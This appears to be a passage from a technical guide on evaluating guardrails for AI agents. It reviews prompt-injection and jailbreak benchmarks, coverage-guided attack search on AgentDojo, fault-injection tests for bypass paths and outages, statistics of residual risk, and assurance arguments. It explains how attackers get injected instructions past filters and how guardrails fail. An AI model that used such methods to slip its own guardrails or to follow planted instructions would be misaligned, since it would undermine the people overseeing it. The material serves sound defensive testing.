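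The first of Chen and colleagues' three main conclusions is that guardrails need to be good at reading structured data. Scores on TraceSafe-Bench correlated strongly with scores on a test of structured data (ρ = 0.79) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. A good jailbreak score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can judge tool calls. One weakness of this correlation is that the researchers measured performance by F1 on a benchmark with roughly 12 harmful trajectories for every harmless one. In a yes-or-no test with that mix, a guardrail that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.96.

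They also conclude that a model's architecture matters more than its size, and that general models consistently beat specialised guardrails. The Qwen3 models indeed did not improve steadily from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. But in the yes-or-no test above, only two general models had a higher balanced accuracy than Llama Guard 3. The general models' clear successes come from the five-category test, where the study reports no results for specialised guardrails.

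The third conclusion is that the models were more accurate on trajectories of 15 or more steps than on those of five steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's actions make up more of the text in a longer trajectory, and the fixed tool descriptions less. But each trajectory contains one inserted fault and ends there, so the result doesn't show that guardrails would detect harm spread over many ordinary steps, as in the example of the salary file.

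### Failures recovered in GuardianAgentBench

Other benchmarks let the agent continue after the guardrail's verdict. *GuardianAgentBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has 580 scenarios in six domains. The researchers ran them with six models on three agent frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara). The best combination of model and framework had an overall accuracy of only 74.8. Stronger models tended to leave out required tool calls, while weaker ones chose the wrong tools or called too many.

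With Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, the researchers' own guardrail recovered 19.9% of the failures at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These rates may differ for other agents. The guardrail did better than safety instructions in the agent's prompt for all six models.

The false positive rate appears to count whole scenarios that succeeded without the guardrail and failed with it. If so, it already includes the effect of repeated checks and does not grow to 18% over a long task. If an agent succeeded in 70% of the 580 scenarios without the guardrail, adding it would prevent about 35 of the 174 failures and turn about 2 of the 406 successes into failures.

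Some of those 35 might have succeeded on a second attempt without any guardrail, because agents behave differently from run to run. A tester can estimate how many by running the unguarded agent twice and counting the failures that become successes. The guardrail also left four fifths of the failures uncorrected. It can reject a wrong call, but it has less to check when the agent omits a call it should have made.

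### Four ways of guarding tool calls

Developers also have to decide what the guardrail should check. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared four set-ups on the same 400 scenarios, which involve payments, health records, email, files and system administration. In the first, the agent had no guardrail. In the second, the guardrail read only the agent's text and let tools run if the text passed. In the third, it checked each proposed tool call before execution. The fourth added plan repair, in which the agent receives the reason for a block and revises its plan. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran every scenario under every set-up:

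| Set-up | Unsafe calls executed | p-value against no guardrail | Tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Text only | 8.1% | 0.060 | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Check before action | 7.7% | 0.027 | 70.8% | 2.2% |
| Check plus plan repair | 7.1% | 0.007 | 71.3% | 1.7% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guardrail had no effect. The result for checks before action is significant at the usual 5% level, and the result for text-only checks just misses it. Verma and colleagues also compared the two directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.744), so the results don't show that checks before action are better. Plan repair added no significant improvement either (p = 0.614). The percentages imply about 1,000 runs of unsafe scenarios per set-up, so the unsafe calls numbered roughly 106, 81, 77 and 71,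 with a difference of only four between text-only checks and checks before action.

The check before tool calls reduced unsafe executions by 27% on its own and by 33% when combined with plan repair. The abstract attributes the 33% reduction to the check.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed unsafe calls in 2.4% of cases with text-only checks and in 6.8% when the guardrail checked the calls themselves. For the other three models together, text-only checks reduced the rate only from 11.5% to 10.0%, while checks before action reduced it to 8.0%. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually makes no tool call either. A developer who tested a text filter with Claude and then switched to another model could lose most of the protection.

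Task completion did not fall under any set-up, although a figure caption in the paper puts it at 34–38% instead of about 70%, without explanation. The agent did not switch to a different unsafe call in any of the 31 cases of plan repair, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of such switches could still be almost 10%. System administration remained dangerous under the best set-up, with an unsafe rate of 16.5%, compared with 21.5% without a guardrail. The researchers work at Responsible AI Labs, which makes RAIL Guard.

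### Guardrails for household robots

An embodied agent controls a body, such as a robot, so its mistakes can cause physical harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails in a simulated home, with 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones. They altered the unsafe instructions with five known kinds of jailbreak. A guardrail could check the instruction before planning (the perception stage), the finished plan (the planning stage), or each movement just before the robot makes it (the control stage).

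Their measures separate detection from damage. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurs in the simulator. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and guardrails that read only text, the results were:

| Guardrail and stage | Safe instructions wrongly stopped | Hazard success rate under attack |
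|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, perception | 2.7% | 17.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, planning | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| EMBGuard, perception | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| EMBGuard, planning | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| RoboGuard, planning | 3.3% | 23.7% |
| RoboSafe, control | 74.9% | 15.1% |

When the same Llama Guard model checked the plan instead of the instruction, its false alarms rose almost sevenfold and it let slightly more harm through. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look dangerous out of context. For example, "pick up the knife" is an ordinary step in making a salad. A guardrail's false positive rate therefore depends on where it is placed, and a developer who moves the guardrail has to measure the rate again.

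RoboSafe allowed the least harm but cut the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 61.9% without a guardrail to 20.7%. With Llama Guard at the perception stage, the robot completed 59.2%. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe stopped 91% of safe instructions.

RoboGuard's results are harder to interpret. In 92.7% of the unsafe runs it never intervened, yet the hazard success rate fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to replanning, in which RoboGuard rejects a plan and the agent writes a new one. But by their definition, RoboGuard intervened in only 7.3% of the runs, too few to explain the fall. They may have counted some runs with a successful replan as bypasses.

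They also measured a latency ratio, the average time per task with the guardrail divided by the time without it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the ratio was 20.4 for RoboSafe, which queries a language model about every movement, and 15.1 for RoboGuard. With GPT-4o the highest ratio was 4.45, so the ratio depends on the agent as well as the guardrail. A low ratio can also be misleading, because a guardrail can lower it by stopping tasks early. This is presumably why Llama Guard had a ratio of 0.91 at the planning stage.

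### Using tool calls to guide a search

A fixed set of attacks covers only the cases its designers thought of, so some testers search for new ones automatically. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep an input if it reaches new code, but an agent runs much the same code whether it reads a calendar or deletes it. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the sequence of tool calls as feedback. Its program records every call the agent makes during a test and keeps the input for further variation if it led to a new sequence. The program creates more variants of inputs that led to a new tool, a new transition from one tool to another or a new sequence.

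They evaluated the method on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings (office work, messaging, travel and banking). Each setting has a set of attacker goals, places (such as emails or web pages) where a tester can insert instructions, and a hand-written check of whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A tester can therefore measure attack success and task completion in the same run.

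For each user task, the method had up to 100 runs of the agent in which to reach as many of the attacker's goals as possible, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with a black-box search that ignores the tool calls:

| Agent's model | Goals reached, black-box search | Goals reached, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

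The researchers wrote the black-box search themselves, modelling it on an earlier tool whose code was not public, so a stronger competitor might narrow the gap. VeriGrey also differs in how it writes test inputs. When Zhang and colleagues switched off only the feedback from tool calls, success for GPT-4.1 fell by 11.1 points, about a third of the total 33-point gain. The drop was largest on goals rated hard, from 43.3% to 21.6%.

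A goal counts as reached if any one of up to 100 runs succeeds, so these percentages are not attack success rates as defined earlier. They are useful for comparing search methods, or the same agent with and without a guardrail under an equal budget. When comparing an agent with and without a guardrail, the tester should also record completed user tasks, as Zhang and colleagues do, because a guardrail that blocks everything would make every search fail.

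### Integration tests

Some failures come from the connections between the parts, and a few deliberate faults in a test installation will reveal them. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that one safe prompt and one bad prompt are not enough to test a guardrail behind a gateway. It recommends tests for direct access to the model, outages and blocks in the middle of a task. Wrong configuration belongs on the same list:

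| Fault to introduce | What should happen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A background job calls the model directly, without the gateway | The call fails | The model's access log shows no request from outside the gateway |
| The guardrail times out or returns a server error | The agent stops safely and logs the failure | No unscreened reply, email or payment after the error |
| The guardrail blocks one step halfway through a task | The agent stops or finds a permitted route, and reports what it has already done | The state of files, bookings and payments |
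| The settings name a missing model or leave out a tool | The system refuses to start or raises an error | Every path still blocks a known test text |

A developer can test for bypasses and wrong settings by adding a rule that always blocks a harmless marker, such as a long random word. The developer then puts the marker into a user message, a web page, an error message from a tool, a tool call and a final answer. If the marker gets through anywhere, that path has no working guardrail. The test requires no judgement about what is harmful, so a program can repeat it after every update. If agents work in a chain, the marker should go through each one, because OpenAI's toolkit checks user input only for the first agent.

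An outage test should check more than the response code, which can indicate success even when the filter is down, as with Microsoft's hosted filter. The tester should cut the connection to the guardrail during a task, ask the agent to send an email, and check whether the email was sent. A fail-closed guardrail should have blocked it. The test should also cover slow responses, because a guardrail that responds just after the time-out can leave the agent acting on one verdict while the log records another.

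Blocking an agent halfway through a task can leave things worse than if it had finished the task or refused it at the start. For example, an agent might move a customer's appointment by cancelling the old one and booking a new one. If the guardrail blocks the booking, the customer has no appointment, even if the block was correct. The tester should block each step in turn and check whether the agent restores the old appointment or tells somebody. The tester should also check retries, because an agent that starts again from the beginning may charge a card twice. AI in Testing Daily also recommends blocking a reply after the model has generated it, because the user's screen has to handle an answer that disappears.

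Before switching on hard blocks, a team can run the guardrail in observe-only mode, where it logs its verdicts but stops nothing. AI in Testing Daily suggests doing this with safe conversations, doubtful ones, and risky ones several sentences long, because context can change a score sharply. The team can then find false alarms in its own traffic without blocking anything for users. It still has to run the tests in the table with blocking on to see how the agent reacts to a block.

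## What passed tests say about security

Suppose a company fuzzes its office assistant's guardrail for a week without a crash, finds that it catches all 300 planted instructions in a test, and cuts the guardrail's connection without an unscreened email going out. These results show that the assistant is secure only if they weren't luck, the test inputs resemble what the assistant will face, the tests can recognise a failure, and nothing important changes afterwards. Statistics help mainly with the first condition.

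### What 300 clean tests show

Let p be the share of attacks that the guardrail misses. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n rule, known as the rule of three, comes from asking how large p can be before a clean run becomes unlikely, with a chance below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, which means a guardrail that misses one attack in 100 would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. At 99% confidence the limit rises to 4.6/n, or 1.5%. A single miss among the 300 raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

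The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. If all 300 were English emails, the result gives no limit for web pages or Vietnamese emails. The limit also holds only if the guardrail wasn't adjusted to pass those tests. A developer who finds three misses, adds three patterns to catch them and reruns the same 300 tests will get a clean result, but that result is almost no evidence of how the guardrail handles other attacks.

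### Five hundred attempts

A miss rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The miss rate has to be below about 0.051/k to keep an attacker with k attempts below a 5% chance of success. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 58 test attacks without a miss for each attempt the attacker can make, or roughly 29,000 for 500 attempts. That is about four times the number of prompts in Artificial Analysis's comparison, including the harmless ones.

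Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that runs without randomness always classifies the same text the same way, so resending a blocked email 500 times achieves nothing. But an attacker who finds a text that gets through can reuse it, possibly against every company with the same guardrail.

The average also doesn't show where the misses are. One guardrail with a 1% miss rate might miss one in 100 attacks of every kind, while another might miss every attack of one kind that makes up 1% of the test set. Both have a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, but an attacker who discovers the second guardrail's weak spot will succeed nearly every time.

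### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but a fuzzer also records which code each input reached. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) used this information to estimate residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal a bug when none has appeared so far. Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, and that testers can estimate this likelihood. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had written in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

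The method comes from ecology. Biologists who catch insects in a rainforest can't count the species they haven't caught, but many species caught only once are a sign that many others remain. In fuzzing, each input is an insect and the path it takes through the program is its species. Let n be the number of inputs and f₁ the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is:

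U ≈ f₁ / n

This works because we can pick one of the n inputs at random and treat it as if it came last. Its path is new only if no other input took it, which has probability f₁/n. The next input should have about the same chance of taking a new path.

Böhme ran a popular guided fuzzer, AFL, on an image library for a week:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
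| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row also uses the number of paths taken exactly twice. Böhme suggests that a tester should continue after 12 hours and could probably stop after 24, because finding one more path would take about 15 minutes. The remaining six days of fuzzing produced no crash.

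Every crash would count as a new path, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. The limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. For 124.8 million independent inputs without a crash, the rule of three would give a limit about 30 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is useful because it covers unexplored code in general, and a guided fuzzer that reaches new code will search around it.

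Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. If a fuzzer testing a guardrail starts from plain emails and almost never produces a valid tool call, a low estimate is no evidence about the code that checks tool calls.

### How guided search distorts the estimate

The Good-Turing formula requires every input to come from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this requirement by design, because it mutates inputs that reached new code, which makes neighbouring code easier to reach. This effect is called adaptive bias. The count of rare paths describes the search so far, but the fuzzer's next discovery can make it easier to reach code that was almost unreachable before.

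Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided fuzzing. If an engineer stops when the estimate looks low enough, actually reaching that level of risk may take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The image library may be a mild example, since the figures after 24 hours imply that about 5,200 paths were reachable, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

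In unguided fuzzing the error goes the other way. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain this with three quantities:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code

If testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, the Good-Turing formula can overestimate the probability that the next input reaches new code, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. In Lee and Böhme's example, the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored part of the program, and the number of pieces reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula divides this number by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are 3 of these, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth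 of its previous size.

For a security decision, an estimate that is too low can end the search early, while one that is too high only wastes computing time. Lee and Böhme also tested three estimators meant for guided fuzzing. One was at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. The other two, including their own, were typically 70 and 30 times too high.

Some researchers propose waiting to make the estimate until the number of program elements covered once equals the number covered twice, because they think guidance matters little by then. In Böhme's example, 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice after a day, so by this rule it was still too early. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test the idea on real programs and on artificial ones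 whose reachable code is known in advance. It was published before any results, so it doesn't show whether the rule works. Meanwhile, a guardrail developer can use guided fuzzing to look for bugs and run a separate unguided campaign for the estimate, which then applies only to unguided inputs.

### Code coverage and neural classifiers

All of these estimates concern code, and a classifier's verdicts depend mostly on numbers that are not code. Suppose a tiny classifier scores an email by its links and its commands to the reader:

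score = 0.8 × links + 1.5 × commands − 4

It flags the email if the score is above zero. A test with two emails, one with six links and one with neither links nor commands, executes every line and both outcomes of the comparison, so coverage is 100%. Suppose somebody mistypes 1.5 as 0.015. Both test emails still get the same verdicts, and coverage is still 100%. But an email with four commands and no links, which used to score 2.0, now scores −3.94 and isn't flagged.

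A neural classifier's decisions depend on millions or billions of weights, but its code runs almost identically on every text. Even in a short fuzzing run, every path found may have been taken by more than one input. The Good-Turing estimate would then be zero, even if the classifier mislabeled half of all emails.

Coverage is still worth measuring for the code around the classifier, such as the parts that decode text, shorten it, parse the score and handle time-outs. For the classifier's verdicts, testers can instead count the kinds of input their tests include. Ten languages, six types of document and eight tools make 480 combinations, so a set of 300 tests leaves at least 180 untested. This count shows which combinations the tests missed but, like code coverage, it doesn't show that any verdict is right.

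### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

A fixed test set is easy to rerun and makes two versions of a guardrail easy to compare, but its inputs don't change in response to the results. In adaptive testing, the tester uses earlier verdicts to choose the next inputs. If a guardrail misses only one kind of attack, which makes up 1% of all attacks, random tests produce about one failure in every 100. After seeing one failure, an adaptive tester or a real attacker can concentrate on similar inputs and find many more.

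In the VeriGrey experiments, the search reached fewer goals when the researchers switched off feedback from tool calls, which is fairly direct evidence that feedback matters. That search used the agent's actions rather than a guardrail's verdicts, but feedback helped for the same reason.

Developers have begun to build adaptive attackers into benchmarks. NEAR AI's *AI Agents Have a Security Problem. We're Fixing It* (2026) announces AttackBench, in which language models play attackers and adjust their approach after each attempt. The first evaluation ran 52 scenarios on four models in three agent frameworks and found a weakness that most of the frameworks shared. According to NEAR AI, its own assistant, IronClaw, had the fewest violations. The announcement gives no violation counts and no results for a fixed set of attacks on the same agents, so it doesn't show how much adapting helped the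 attackers. Because NEAR AI's own product ranked first, someone outside the company should repeat the evaluation.

Adaptive tests are harder to interpret when they find nothing. The attempts depend on one another, so 300 failures don't show that the attack success rate is below 1%. The result also depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so a useful report states all three, including whether the testers could see the guardrail's verdicts. "Two experienced testers found no way through in 80 hours" is a weaker claim than "secure", but a buyer can compare it with the effort a real attacker might make.

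### A useful layer or a security boundary

Specialists disagree about how much an agent's safety should depend on a filter. A security boundary, such as a password check, is a point where the system must stop every unauthorised action, while a defensive layer only has to make attacks harder.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues against relying on a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a command in the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the stranger's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence and predicts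 what comes next, so it has no such separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

This argument applies to filters as well as the model. There are unlimited ways to reword the bad phrases a filter looks for, and a judge that is itself a language model can misread hostile text just as the agent can. David C recommends that designers concentrate on fixed rules that limit what the system can do. For example, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges would drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open the salary files, whatever the email contained. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model.

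David C sees some use for filters, since he accepts that some techniques make injection harder. He warns mainly against products that claim to "stop" it. He also expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, which gives defenders a chance to notice the failed ones.

That is much of the reason to use filters as one layer of defense. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of jailbreak guardrails, call checks on input a "first line of defense" and treat checks on output as the last. If a filter catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. With the same filter, the chance falls to 14% if the company suspends the sender after three blocks. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily get new accounts, or can practise on another copy of the filter where the company doesn't see the failures.

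Two adaptive campaigns against the same agent by testers of similar skill, one with the filter and one without, would show how much the layer helps. If getting through takes 40 hours with the filter and two without, the filter slows attackers considerably. If it takes two and a half hours with the filter, the filter adds little protection against skilled attackers, though it may still stop careless ones. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions, harmful actions were rarer under the judge than under manual approval, which supports the layer in ordinary use. But the comparison counts actions that users hadn't asked for, so it shows little about how well the judge would withstand a determined attacker.

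A company would need much more than this to justify treating a filter as a boundary. It would help if skilled, well-funded testers repeatedly failed to get past several versions of the filter, but each new way through that they find after an update counts against it. The company would also need a reason to expect the next tester to fail, comparable to the separation of commands and data in a database. No published result in the benchmarks and experiments above comes close to that standard, so David C's position is the safer basis for an agent that can move money or send out files. The company can still run the filter, but set the agent's permissions as though the filter had already failed.

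### Claim, evidence and assumption

An assurance argument makes this reasoning explicit. It starts with a precise claim, gives the evidence for it, and lists the assumptions under which the evidence is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, proposes a five-step process in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It wrote the process for companies that want to prevent users from getting harmful help from a model. In indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim, but the same steps work for the office assistant:

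1. State the requirement, including the attackers and the assumptions. For example: an outsider who can only send email can't make the assistant send a company file to an unapproved address, assuming that the outsider has no employee's password.
2. Describe the safeguards. AISI separates those that act inside the system, those that control who has access, and those that keep the others effective over time. The assistant might have an injection filter, a fixed list of approved addresses, and a person who reviews both every month.
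3. Collect evidence, such as results from fixed datasets, automated attacks and human testers. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification so that others can criticise it.

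The third step for the assistant shows how assumptions turn into further claims. The rule that the mail tool sends only to approved addresses is simple enough to prove, as in the proofs about Cedar, or to test very thoroughly. But it protects the files only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, which is an assumption until somebody checks it. The marker test covers the known paths, but ruling out unknown ones takes different evidence, such as network settings that block every connection except the mail tool's.

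With this rule, meeting the requirement no longer depends on the recall of a filter that has passed 300 tests. The filter still reduces other harm, such as a misleading reply to an approved supplier, and the company can make a more modest claim about that.

A company may also need to turn the evidence into a decision. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A hypothetical developer measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards. It enters the result, along with estimates of the AI system's dangerous abilities and of the likely attackers, into a model that estimates how far such obstacles would deter real misuse. The developer can then compare the resulting level of risk with a limit set in advance.

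AISI suggests testing the components separately and then combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. Suppose the filter misses 10% of planted instructions, and the agent's model obeys 20% of all planted instructions when there is no filter. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of harm, but only if the two failures are independent. If the model obeys every planted instruction that gets past the filter, the chance is 10%. Wang and colleagues' survey avoids the need to multiply by measuring the share of attacks that succeed against the guardrail and model together, as well as the share that pass the guardrail.

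### The claims that each test supports

The same method can be applied to each kind of test. The last column lists the evidence that would reduce the gap, though it seldom removes it:

| Test | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | What would help close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing for crashes | The code survives inputs like those the fuzzer generated | The verdicts are right | Stated invariants, then labelled examples |
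| Fuzzing with invariants or a second implementation | The code follows the stated rules on generated inputs | The rules are the right ones | Human review, and tests at the limits of each rule |
| Proof about a rule engine | The engine's model has a stated property for every input | The running code matches the model, and the policy matches the owner's intention | Differential testing, and tests of each policy |
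| Metamorphic tests | Verdicts are stable under the tested changes | Stable verdicts are correct | Labels for a sample that includes unchanged verdicts |
| Detection benchmark | Recall and false positive rate on texts like those in the set | The same rates on a company's own traffic or against adaptive attackers | A labelled sample of that traffic, and adaptive testing |
| Speed and load test | The delay at the tested load | Safe behaviour above that load | Raising the load until checks time out, and counting unscreened texts |
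| Benchmark with a running agent | Rates of harm and completion for those tasks, that model and those tools | The same rates for other tasks or models | Repeating the test for each new model, and monitoring real use |
| Integration tests with deliberate faults | The tested paths reach the guardrail and fail as intended | No other path exists | A list of everything the agent can connect to, and a block on the rest |
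| Adaptive testing | Testers with a stated skill, access and budget failed to get through | Nobody else will | Independent testers, bigger budgets, and limits on the damage |

A high score in one row can't make up for a missing test in another. For example, running ten billion fuzz inputs doesn't improve the evidence about a filter's recall, and even a filter with 99% recall can't check an email that never reaches it.

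### When earlier results expire

A test result is evidence about the version and settings that were tested. After a change, the developer has to work out which results still apply, based on what changed.

If the developer replaces the guardrail's model, prompt template or written policy, all earlier measurements of its verdicts no longer apply. Fuzz results for the surrounding code remain valid as long as that code and the format of the model's answers stay the same. If the code changes, the Good-Turing estimate no longer applies either, but the developer can start the new campaign with the old corpus.

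Some test results can still hold after a rule is added to a filter. If the filter blocks a text whenever any pattern matches, an extra pattern can only add blocks. Recall on the old test set can't fall, so the old figure is still a minimum, but the false positive rate may have risen and needs to be measured again. In a filter that rewrites text, recall can fall because the new rule may alter a passage that a later rule would have caught. Removing or editing a pattern can lower recall in either kind of filter.

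If the developer saved the guardrail's scores, a program can recalculate recall and the false positive rate for a new threshold in seconds. But a shorter time-out requires a new load test, and it may lower recall if the guardrail fails open.

Replacing the agent's model doesn't change the guardrail's verdicts on a fixed set of texts, but it may change which texts the guardrail receives and how the agent responds to a block. Results from testing the running agent therefore no longer apply once the model changes. In the RAIL Guard experiments, a text filter that worked well with Claude was much less effective with the other models. Adding a tool also makes old results out of date, even if the model stays the same, because the tool adds actions that the tests didn't cover and may open a path around the guardrail.

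The provider of a hosted guardrail may change the model without the customer noticing. To check for changes, the customer can send the same 400 texts every night and compare the verdicts with the previous ones. If the guardrail normally gives repeatable verdicts, any difference is a reason to rerun the full tests. If nothing differs, by the rule of three, up to 0.75% of similar texts could still have changed verdicts, so the nightly check can't replace a periodic full test.

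Test results can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. AISI's example safety case therefore calls for measuring risk continuously after launch, for instance through a programme that pays people who report new ways past the safeguards. If the estimated risk goes above the agreed limit, the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict the system. Restricting the office assistant could mean withdrawing its permission to send email until the new tests are finished.
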